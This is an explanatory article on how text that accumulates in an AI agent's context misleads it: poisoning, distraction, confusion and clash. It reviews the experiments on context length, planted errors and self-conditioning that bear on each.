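# Context poisoning, distraction, confusion and clash: how accumulated context misleads AI agents

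## What fills an agent's context, and the four failures named in 2025

Context poisoning, context distraction, context confusion and context clash are four ways that the text an AI agent accumulates while it works can mislead it. The writer Drew Breunig set them out together in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* on 22 June 2025. By then, several leading models could take in a million tokens of text at once, and many developers hoped to put every document, tool and instruction an agent might need into one long prompt. Breunig objected that longer contexts do not produce better responses and that overloaded ones make agents fail in surprising ways. The four terms soon appeared in courses, company guides and research papers. Some of the supporting examples were anecdotes, and most of the experiments testing them came later.

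### How the context grows

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text the model receives for one response. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, including both the input and the response (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model cannot open a file or run a program itself, so it writes a request, called a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. The harness also supplies the tool definitions, which describe the functions the model may call. For example, the definition of Codex's "shell" function gives its name, a line on what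 it does (it runs a command and returns the output) and its arguments, such as the command and a time limit.

Suppose that a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The first few calls might look like this, with invented token counts:

| Call to the model | What the harness has added | Tokens added | Context in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions (3,000), tool definitions (6,000), the user's request (200) | 9,200 | 9,200 |
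| 2 | The model's request to run the tests (100), the test report (4,000) | 4,100 | 13,300 |
| 3 | A request to open a source file (100), the file (12,000) | 12,100 | 25,400 |
| 4 | A change to the file (600), a confirmation (50) | 650 | 26,050 |
| 5 | A second request to run the tests (100), the new report (4,000) | 4,100 | 30,150 |

By the fifth call the context holds two test reports, and the older one describes a program that no longer exists. The file from the third call is out of date as well. Nothing has gone wrong yet; this is simply how a plain agent works. *HyMem* (2026), which proposes keeping an agent's planning apart from its tool output, writes the context after step t as

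Cₜ = (P, q, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where P stands for the standing instructions, q for the user's request, and each pair (a, o) for an action and the observation that came back. Nothing ever leaves the list. If the bug proves stubborn and every further step adds 4,000 tokens, the fortieth call carries about 170,000 tokens. The user's request made up 2% of the first context and makes up roughly 0.1% of this one. *HyMem* describes the same drift in general terms: the record of execution grows faster than the information that matters for planning, so the share of the latter shrinks.

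Agents in regular use have more in their context than the example does. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) also lists retrieved documents, summaries from memory and system-level policies as parts of an agent's context.

Leaving old material in place can save money. The harness Bolin describes resends the whole conversation with each call, so the model in the example would receive about 3.7 million tokens over forty calls. Providers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation, but only for the part of a prompt that exactly matches the beginning of a previous one. Bolin explains that Codex therefore avoids editing earlier messages. If the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a message with the new directory and leaves the message with the old directory in the context.

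When the context window runs short, the harness usually turns to compaction, replacing older history with a shorter summary. In the example, a summary of 2,000 tokens would reduce the context from 170,000 tokens to 11,200. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the model in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, summarises its own history, with instructions to keep design decisions and unresolved bugs. It then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that summaries can omit or distort important facts about the state of the task. A mistake in a summary is also harder to notice than one in a full history, because the reports that would contradict it are no longer in the context.

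### Breunig's four definitions

Context poisoning, as Breunig defines it, happens when a hallucination (something false that the model made up) or another error gets into the context and the agent repeatedly refers to it. The coding agent might record in its notes that the bug is in the file that reads dates, when it is elsewhere, and spend the next thirty calls on that file. Breunig took the term from Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models, along with the example of a Pokémon-playing agent that pursued goals it could not reach.

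Context distraction happens when the context grows so long that the model focuses on it too much, "neglecting what it learned during training". The coding agent would repeat edits it had already tried instead of finding a new approach. The main source is again the Gemini report, whose Pokémon agent tended to repeat old actions once its history grew long.

In context confusion, the model uses superfluous content and responds poorly as a result. A coding agent with a dozen database functions in its context might query a database that has nothing to do with the bug. Breunig's evidence for this came from tool-use tests in which models did worse when they had more tools to choose from.

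Context clash occurs when new information or tools conflict with something already in the context. For example, one instruction file might require version 3.9 of a programming language while another requires version 3.12. Breunig calls this a more problematic version of confusion because the material is directly relevant to the task and contradicts other parts of the prompt. He drew on a study in which researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce revealed the details of a task over several turns and found that scores fell steeply.

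These definitions differ in kind, which affects how they can be tested. A person can check whether a statement is false, or whether two instructions contradict each other, without running the model. Distraction has to be inferred from the model's behaviour, because it concerns the balance between the context and what the model learned in training, which can't be seen in the text. Confusion by definition requires a bad result, so irrelevant material that the model ignores does not count. Length appears only in the definition of distraction, although the post is also titled *How Long Contexts Fail*.

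Four days later, on 26 June, Breunig's *How to Fix Your Context* restated the definitions and offered six remedies: retrieving only relevant information, loading only the tool definitions a task needs, giving each subtask its own context, pruning irrelevant material, summarising the history, and storing notes outside the context.

### How the names spread

The posts came out just as developers were adopting the phrase "context engineering" for the work of choosing what a model sees at each step. The programmer Simon Willison recommended both posts on the forum Hacker News and said the timing was a coincidence. On 2 July, *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide from the agent-software company LangChain, credited Breunig with outlining the ways in which longer contexts cause trouble. The technical publisher O'Reilly reprinted the two posts as a single article and held a half-hour session on the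 four failures at its online event *AI Superstream*. It is also preparing a handbook of context engineering with Breunig as editor.

The list then became teaching material. Microsoft includes all four names in its beginners' course on agents. Splunk's *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Production*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, presents them as patterns that every agent builder will eventually encounter. In the research literature, Vishnyakova's *Context Engineering* (2026) uses the four to diagnose how context breaks down and groups them under the term "context rot". Vishnyakova attributes that grouping to Breunig, but neither of the June posts contains the term. Anthropic uses it more narrowly, for the decline in a model's recall as the number of tokens rises.

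The meanings of these terms have since shifted a little. The course lesson *Why short context fails* drops distraction and keeps poisoning, confusion and clash, noting that all three can occur in a short context. It also redefines clash as information that is too dissimilar, and confusion as information that is too similar, such as two tools with almost the same description. A test with near-duplicate tools is therefore relevant to the lesson's version of confusion, but it covers only part of Breunig's, which includes any superfluous material that the model uses badly.

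Breunig still uses the original four failures. The abstract of a November 2026 talk, QCon San Francisco's *Avoiding Prompt Debt & Other Context Failures* (2026), describes a deliberately simple bug-patching agent that Breunig breaks through distraction, confusion, clash and poisoning in turn. A month earlier, in *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recalled that O'Reilly had asked in June 2025 whether a book on the subject would be obsolete within weeks. Breunig replied that giving clear, consistent instructions without noise would remain difficult however good the models became. This forecast does not establish whether a failure seen in the models of early 2025 still occurs in those of late 2026.

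### What would count as experimental support

The popularity of the names shows that developers find them useful, but it is poor evidence that four distinct mechanisms exist, because much of the later writing draws on the same posts and the same few examples. Vishnyakova, for instance, illustrates distraction with the Pokémon agent and clash with the Microsoft and Salesforce study, as Breunig had.

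It is hard to test any one category by watching an agent at work, because everything changes together. At its fortieth call, the coding agent has a longer context than at its fifth, with more of its own actions and more outdated reports in it. There have also been more chances for an error to enter, and the remaining problem is probably harder, since the easy repairs have already failed. If the agent now does badly, any of these could be the reason.

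An experiment can tell the possible causes apart only if it varies the suspected cause while the task and the length of the context stay fixed. Let S(x, T, L) be the share of runs in which a model solves task T with a context of L tokens. Set x to 1 when the suspect material is present, and to 0 when harmless material of the same length takes its place. The effect of the material is then

S(1, T, L) − S(0, T, L),

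measured over enough runs to smooth out chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

A test of poisoning can keep the context length equal fairly easily by using a true version of a note in one run and a false version in another. A test of clash can use a second document that either agrees with the first or contradicts it. Confusion is harder to test because the padding that keeps the length equal is itself superfluous. The experimenter can instead compare kinds of irrelevant material, such as tools that resemble the right one and tools that plainly do not. For distraction, the natural comparison replaces the agent's own past actions with other text of equal length. That would test whether the history draws the model into repetition. Testing the role of length, which is also part of the definition, requires a further comparison that varies the length but keeps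 the kind of history the same.

A field observation falls well short of this standard, even when it is described accurately. The Gemini report calls its observation of repetition in the Pokémon agent anecdotal. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work through a computer's command line, shows how easily such a sign can mislead. In one training campaign, a wrong setting caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents began to repeat finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone who saw only the repetition might have diagnosed distraction, an excess of history, when the agents had too little. *T1* therefore treats a rising number of turns as ambiguous, because it can also reflect useful extra work or repetition that the training rewards.

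Correlations are similarly hard to interpret. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of very long exploration tasks, tracked how the entropy of one model's output, a measure of its unpredictability, changed during runs. The model was GLM-4.5, and its median entropy fell steadily in three environments. The paper takes this to suggest "in-context locking", in which an agent gets stuck in its early habits. The fall in entropy alone can't show whether this happened, because output also becomes more predictable when an agent has worked out how its environment behaves and has good reason to settle on a method, or when later steps repeat a fixed format.

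*LOCA-bench* (2026) comes closer because it controls how far the context grows, but its explanations of why agents fail come from reading the runs afterwards. In one run, an agent received a list of 100 catalogue items, none of them suitable, and, without checking the rest of the catalogue, concluded that no suitable product existed. The paper classifies this as insufficient exploration, but it could also be called distraction or confusion using Breunig's list.

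A remedy can work without showing what caused the failure. In one of the tool-use tests that Breunig cites as evidence of confusion, a small model failed with 46 tools and succeeded with 19. Removing 27 tool definitions cuts irrelevant material but also shortens the context, and either change could explain the improvement.

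## What length alone does to performance

A model can do worse simply because its context is long, so a test of any of the four categories has to keep the length fixed. Researchers have measured this effect since at least 2023, mostly in question answering, arithmetic and programming. They found large drops in performance in small open models and smaller, less regular drops in commercial models. A model released in September 2026 shows almost no drop on one retrieval test.

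### Context rot and the 32,000-token limit

Context rot is the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. The term comes from a comment by the Hacker News user Workaccount2, which Willison (2025) quoted on 18 June 2025. Workaccount2 wrote that quality drops quickly as a context grows, particularly when it fills with "distractions and dead ends", and that with Gemini 2.5 the rot became apparent at around 100,000 tokens even in a good context. The retrieval company Chroma used the term in the title of a study that July, and some later accounts, such as hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), credit Chroma or its researcher Kelly Hong with coining it.

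Workaccount2's comment claimed both that bad material degrades a context and that length degrades even a good one. The term "context rot" still has both meanings. Willison soon described Breunig's four failures as patterns of context rot, which may explain why Vishnyakova credits Breunig with grouping them that way. Used this broadly, the term describes a symptom without specifying its cause.

Breunig's figure for length has the same problem. In the post on the four failures, Breunig describes a "distraction ceiling", a length beyond which a model starts to misbehave, and puts it at around 32,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and lower for smaller models. The number comes from the data company Databricks, where Leng, Havens and colleagues gave 20 models questions along with passages retrieved by a search system (*Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, 2024). They raised the total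 from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens by adding more passages. Llama 3.1 405B's performance began to decline after 32,000 tokens, but o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept improving up to 100,000.

Each added passage might contain the answer or be useless, so these curves show the net effect of more information and more clutter. The models also failed in different ways. At greater lengths, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer, citing copyright. DBRX, Databricks' own model, summarised the passages instead of answering the question, and Mixtral produced repeated or random text. Little of this resembles what Breunig means by distraction, where an agent relies too heavily on its past actions. The 32,000 figure describes one 2024 model on one kind of task, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

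### Padding a problem that stays the same

A cleaner test keeps the problem fixed and adds irrelevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into evidence and a question and put padding between them. In their simplest task, variable summation, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three. The other problems came from standard tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval). Du and colleagues ran all the experiments on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and some of them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

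A model might fail a padded problem because it cannot find the evidence. To check this, separate runs required the open models to recite the evidence and question exactly, with any deviation counted as a failure. With inputs padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%. Much of the decline occurred at shorter lengths. On variable summation, with inputs of about 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 59 points from a starting score of 96%, while its recitation score fell by 8 points.

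The essays used as padding in those runs could themselves have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses shrank, but at 30,000 spaces both open models still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 on variable summation. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model had to calculate x3 = x2 + 46. It calculated that x2 was 100, then wrote that it did not have the value of x2. Even with the evidence moved to the end, directly before the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

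In the strictest version, they masked the padding so that the model's calculations ignored it. The model then worked from the same words as in the short problem, and only the positions of those words differed, with a gap of up to 30,000 tokens between the evidence and the question. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of padding.

| Model | Padding | Variable summation | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
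|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral 7B | masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | spaces | 0.0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | spaces | 0.0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | spaces | unclear | −6.0 | −67.6 | −4.8 |

(The published figures for Claude on variable summation are identical to those for HumanEval, probably through a copying error.)

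For the two open models, this is strong evidence that length lowers performance even without distraction, since masked padding contains nothing that could distract. Du and colleagues connect the effect to earlier work on a positional bias that models acquire in training. The commercial models were much steadier, apart from Claude's collapse on MMLU, so the abstract's range of drops, 13.9% to 85%, describes GPT-4o and Gemini poorly. Claude's collapse is hard to interpret because the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, were not given the recitation test. Tens of thousands of blank spaces are also an unusual input, and an agent with 30,000 tokens of test reports may lose more or less performance than these models did.

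Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recited the relevant evidence, then solved the problem in a fresh, short context. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without padding, it also raised the score, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a few points of the gain probably come from the reciting and the rest from the shorter context.

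Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Hong and two colleagues hid a sentence in a collection of essays or research papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They kept both the same while testing eight lengths of surrounding text and eleven positions for the sentence. Performance declined as the text grew, and declined faster when the question had less in common with the wording of the answer. The stronger models could handle these harder question-answer pairs in short inputs, so the pairs were not too difficult on their own. The position of the sentence made no notable difference.

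The surrounding text affected performance even when its length stayed the same. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled its sentences into random order. Adding sentences that nearly answered the question also lowered performance, which is relevant to context confusion. No filler is neutral, so any measured effect of length is specific to the kind of text used.

Chroma's most realistic test used 306 questions about earlier conversations. Models received either the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Scores on both versions rose when models could reason before answering, but a gap remained. Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. Asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet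 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. With the long version, models also have to find the relevant parts among some misleading passages, so the gap isn't due to length alone.

In another test, the models had to copy a string of up to 10,000 repeated words with one odd word in it. All of them got worse as the string grew, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text. But a longer string also requires a longer answer, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. According to hamel.dev, Hong said in a talk that no model came first in every experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing best at copying words and GPT-4.1 at finding the hidden sentence. This fits poorly with the idea of a distraction ceiling, which assigns each model a single length.

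### Separating length from the number of steps

An agent's context grows because the agent does things, so a longer context usually means more steps. More steps lower the chance of success even if the context does no harm at all. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability

r^H.

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would complete 82% of ten-step tasks and 45% of forty-step tasks.

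In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of context length by testing nine models on synthetic tasks, such as updating several account balances through a series of operations. The natural version gave each operation in its own message and kept the full history in the context. The compressed version used the same number of messages but replaced the older history with a record of the current state. The third version gave all the operations in one message. Mittal calls this version "padded", although it contains no filler.

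Mittal measured how the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) changed when the number of operations doubled. Each doubling cut the odds by about 36% in the natural version, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the single message (log-odds slopes of −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40). Since shortening the context made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that the decline is caused by the number of steps, not the length of the context.

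That goes further than the experiment allows. Compression shortened the context but also removed earlier work that the model could have used, which Mittal calls "the scaffold of its own prior reasoning". Losing that work may have caused the steeper decline. Showing that length is harmless would require runs that keep the same steps and full history but add irrelevant text, which none of the three versions did. The comparison also left out the one task in which the agent chose its own tool calls. On that task, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at two and four steps, but only 27% of the time at sixteen.

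The simple formula does not fit all of Mittal's data either. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, which could be due to length, self-conditioning (earlier errors in the context causing new ones) or both. Mittal's forecast of 42% success on eight-step benchmark tasks does not follow from the stated average reliability of 0.61 per step, which would give about 2%. Most of the nine models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024. Even so, a decline over a long run is not evidence about context until someone has accounted for the number of steps.

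*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) kept the steps the same and changed the added text. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, received 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the record if its code had appeared before. In 20 undisturbed runs, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, although the context grew roughly fourfold between step 100 and step 400.

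Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. Only the record itself entered the history, so at step 100 the prompt was only about 800 tokens longer than in the undisturbed runs. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and addition suffered much less, if at all. A fairly small insertion next to the current record did damage that a much longer, orderly history had not, so total length would have been a poor predictor of this failure.

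Serval's follow-up experiments show why a control has to match in both length and form. A list of the codes seen so far had also broken the count in all 20 runs, at a median of step 18 against step 114 for the irrelevant block, even though the list was shorter. In a draft, Serval attributed this to the list's content. The follow-up used a list with the same layout but codes that never occurred in the ledger, and the two prompts differed in size by a median of 0.14%. Both lists broke the count in 19 of 20 runs, at about the same point. Serval withdrew the explanation but noted that the estimates were too imprecise to prove that the lists were equally harmful.

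A second matched control gave a clearer result. With the irrelevant block still in place, Serval added a short reminder of the correct count before each record, and the count stayed right in all 20 runs. When neutral text with the same number of tokens replaced the reminder, 19 of 20 runs had errors. Length cannot explain this difference. The information in the reminder probably does, though its wording also differed from that of the neutral text. These results all come from one small model and a very simple counter.

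### How much of the effect remains in late 2026

The longest series of published scores by length comes from MRCR v2, a test in which a long conversation contains eight very similar requests and the model has to retrieve a particular one, such as the fifth. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collects OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the coding-tool vendor CodingFleet gives the figure for GPT-5.5. The two newest rows are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026. A dash means the source gives no score for that length.

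| Model | 4,000–8,000 tokens | 128,000–256,000 | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 77.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 lost about 61 points between the shortest and longest inputs, while GPT-6 Astra stays within four points of a perfect score at up to a million tokens. Willison (2026) commented in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties of long contexts. But CodingFleet reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this test at a million tokens and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 32.2%.

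MRCR measures whether a model can find something, but the open models in Du and colleagues' study could find the evidence and still get the answer wrong. OpenAI's table has no comparable test in which a reasoning problem stays the same while the input grows. GraphWalks requires more than retrieval, because the model has to trace connections through a network. The website Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 91.1 on one GraphWalks task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. But as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input contains a larger network, so the task gets harder as well as longer. On another GraphWalks task, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

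Anthropic's newer releases, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, do not settle how much length alone reduces performance. Their *System Card* (2026) lists only one benchmark under long context, ProgramBench, and does not include GraphWalks. The best recent scores show that length now reduces performance very little when a model only has to find a passage, but they do not show how much it affects reasoning or a repair that takes forty steps.

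### What a fair test has to hold fixed

A fair test should match both the length of the context and the distance between the relevant material and the question, because the open models Du and colleagues tested lost accuracy when only that distance changed. The harmless text that replaces the suspect material should also have the same layout, as Serval's second list of codes did.

In a test with an agent, both versions must have the same number of steps and contain everything the agent needs. The model, its reasoning setting and the harness should also stay the same. OpenAI's harness Codex, for example, can now let GPT-6 Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, so two agents that have taken the same number of steps may have very different contexts.

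It also helps to run the comparison at more than one length, because harmful material may do more damage in a long context than in a short one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent solves 90% of its tasks with a true note in a context of 10,000 tokens, and 70% with a false note. At 100,000 tokens it solves 60% with the true note and 40% with the false one. The false note lowers the success rate by 20 points at either length, and the extra length lowers it by 30. Someone who compared only the short context containing the true note with the long context containing the false one might blame the whole 50-point drop on the note. If the agent instead solved only 15% with the false note at 100,000 tokens, the note would lower the rate by 45 points there, which would mean that its harm grew with length.

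## Context poisoning: false statements that persist

Context poisoning happens in three steps: an error arises, the agent or its harness writes it into the context, and the model treats it as fact in later calls. The coding agent with the wrong file in its notes would go through all three. Under Breunig's definition, the agent must refer to the error repeatedly, so a false note that it ignores does not count. Security writers also use the term for false content that someone plants.

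Anyone with the agent's log can establish the first two steps fairly easily, by comparing a statement with the facts and checking whether it is still in the context fifty calls later. The third step needs an experiment, because an agent that keeps pursuing a false goal might be reading the goal in its notes or making the same mistake afresh each time. Comparing runs with a false note to runs with a true one can show which is happening.

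### The Pokémon agent and the missing TEA

Breunig's example comes from Google's account of an agent that played *Pokémon Blue* using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the harness, which gave the model a screenshot and data from the game's memory, and turned the model's replies into button presses. The harness stored the actions in the context, replaced them with a summary every 100 turns, and compressed the accumulated summaries every 1,000 turns. The model also kept a list of goals, with a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal at the top. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini checked the same context for hallucinations.

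In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink bought from a vending machine. In the later remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the guard wants TEA, an item that does not exist in the original. Gemini concluded several times that it needed the TEA and spent many hours trying to find it or give it to the guard.

This error came from what the model had learned in training about a different version of the game. In that respect it is the opposite of context distraction, in which the model underuses what it learned in training. Once such an error is in the goals or a summary, it can remain in the context long after the harness has removed the turn where it arose. A false goal takes up only a line, so poisoning does not require a very long context.

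Google's account uses the term "context poisoning" for the worst cases, in which false information about the game had spread to many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. This information often took a very long time to undo. In one case, the agent planned to walk into a house and out again in case the guard had moved. In another, it let all its Pokémon faint when it could have walked out. Fainting returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center at the cost of half their money.

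The TEA episode is good evidence that an error arose, but weaker evidence that the context made it persist. A model that has learned from the remakes that the guard wants TEA can make the same mistake on every call, even with accurate notes. For the second run, the prompt told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Several hallucinations from other games did not return, although the instruction may also have kept the agent from using some useful knowledge. Because this change addressed the source of the errors, it does not show how much the goals and summaries had contributed. Google's account lists the second instance of Gemini among the causes of the agent's fixations, so it was not a reliable safeguard.

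### How earlier mistakes lead to new ones

A few months later, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of errors in the context, reported in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its value to a running total and reply with only the new total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

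To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and made a chosen share of them wrong. They then measured accuracy at a later turn, such as the hundredth. The example below uses invented values and has one error, in the second turn.

| Turn | Word and value | Total in a correct history | Total in an altered history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river, 12 | 12 | 12 |
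| 2 | chair, −5 | 7 | 9 (planted error) |
| 3 | plant, 30 | the model should reply 37 | a reply of 39 counts as correct |

The true total after the third turn is 37, but Sinha and colleagues scored only whether the model did the latest addition correctly, whatever total it started from. In the altered history, a reply of 39 counts as correct because 9 + 30 = 39, even though it carries over the earlier mistake. A reply of 41 would count as a new error.

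Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, which the researchers attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they raised the share of wrong replies in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Length cannot explain this additional loss, because the altered histories had the same format and almost the same length.

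Larger models did better with long histories but not with errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this happens because language models are trained largely to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a long run of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

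The effect disappeared in thinking models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. At turn 100, the Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing the reasoning of earlier turns from the context may have helped.

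Prompting was less effective. When prompted to write out their steps, Gemma 3 models still made more errors when their history contained errors. Telling them to check the previous total before each addition helped at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from this instruction and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

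Removing old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept an accurate total for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and it did better with fewer turns. Removing turns also shortened the context, so the gain may not come entirely from removing errors. A running sum is also an especially easy case because the model needs only the latest total, whereas an agent repairing a program may need a test report from twenty calls ago.

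Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated records of failed runs and identified those where an agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output. They estimate that this happened in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant). These figures rest on their reading of the records, as they did not rerun the tasks with a corrected history. In one WebShop example, the agent endlessly reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results, which would fit Breunig's description of distraction equally well.

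### The same wrong answer, repeated

The planted errors in the running-sum test varied from turn to turn, while *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) repeated a single wrong answer. The user asked a model to solve a problem, the assistant gave the wrong answer, and this exchange was repeated up to ten times before the model had to give its own answer. In another version, the user suggested the wrong answer. Nothing in the conversation indicated that it was wrong. Wrong early answers also occur without being planted in split prompts, where a user reveals the details of a task over several turns.

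The study's three commercial models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 problems about geometric shapes, their accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's own and by 39% when it came from the user. On programming problems, their accuracy fell by an average of 36% after five wrong attempts and 45% after a wrong suggestion. The programming test used 50 problems that each model had already failed once, so its results apply to unusually hard problems.

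Performance fell further with more repetition. Across six multiple-choice tests, three small open models lost between 10% and 42% of their performance after one wrong answer and between 24% and 62% after five. Five exchanges also make a longer context than one, so the added length could explain part of the difference.

Nam and colleagues also counted how often the models copied the planted answer, which context length can't easily explain. They gave seven small open models difficult science questions with four options each. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would choose the planted one about a third of the time. After five repetitions, the planted option made up 65% to 94% of the models' wrong answers, and after ten, 75% to 99%. The researchers had chosen the planted option at random, so most of these mistakes were not ones the models would have made anyway. A model's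 ability to solve a problem without the planted answer was a poor predictor of whether it would resist that answer.

This is closer to Breunig's definition than the running sum is, because the model repeats the same false statement as its answer. But models copy correct content too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a correct program five times, it wrote one identical program in all 50 of its attempts at three of the five problems. Copying is therefore more general than poisoning, and it does harm when the copied answer is wrong or the task calls for a new approach.

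The results also limit what can be concluded from the Qwen3 thinking models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy even though the study gave it up to 2,048 tokens to reason before answering. One difference is that the running-sum task leaves the dictionary and all the words in the context, so a model has what it needs to recalculate the total, while a hard geometry problem has no such simple check.

Training can reduce the effect, at least in small models. Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models of two to four billion parameters on conversations containing planted errors. Their accuracy was higher than after the same training without planted errors, on average by 43% when the assistant had made the mistake and by 60% when the user had. With three planted mistakes in the conversation, the training raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the science questions from 4% to 34%, where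 guessing would give 25%, but it did not raise Qwen3 4B's average over three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The training also did not reliably help models correct their own attempts over several turns.

### What happens to a single false fact

A history of arithmetic slips differs from a false fact about the world. In the running-sum test, no particular error matters, and the scoring ignores the inherited one. If the coding agent has noted the wrong file, however, the content of that one note matters. A model could therefore be immune to self-conditioning and still be easy to poison. If it adds correctly to a false total at every turn, it gets a perfect score by Sinha and colleagues' measure, although every total it reports is wrong. In a small test of this kind in *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), one wrong subtotal made all five later totals wrong. Kwon points out that the arithmetic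 guarantees this result once a model builds on the number it receives.

In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether false statements persist by comparing conversations that differed in one fact. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns with an assistant that remembered details such as the user's preferences, plans and routines. In the third turn, they gave the assistant either a correct reply or an almost identical one that contained a false statement, then followed the conversation for the remaining twelve turns. Two open models with seven billion parameters played the assistant, and a larger model played the user.

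In the next turn, the assistant's replies contained the false statement 58 percentage points more often than in the correct version for one model and 64 points more often for the other. Twelve turns after the error, the differences were 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the memory, and even after the assistant had stopped mentioning the false statement, it often repeated it when asked about the fact directly. So an error can seem to have gone because the conversation has moved on, then return when the subject comes up again.

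Xiao and colleagues also tested where an error has to be corrected. Three turns after the error, they corrected the assistant's memory, the recent dialogue, or both. The table shows how much more often one of the models then gave the false answer to direct questions than it did in a conversation that had never contained the error.

| Repair | Remaining difference, in percentage points | Reduction |
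|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Dialogue only | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 | 70.2% |
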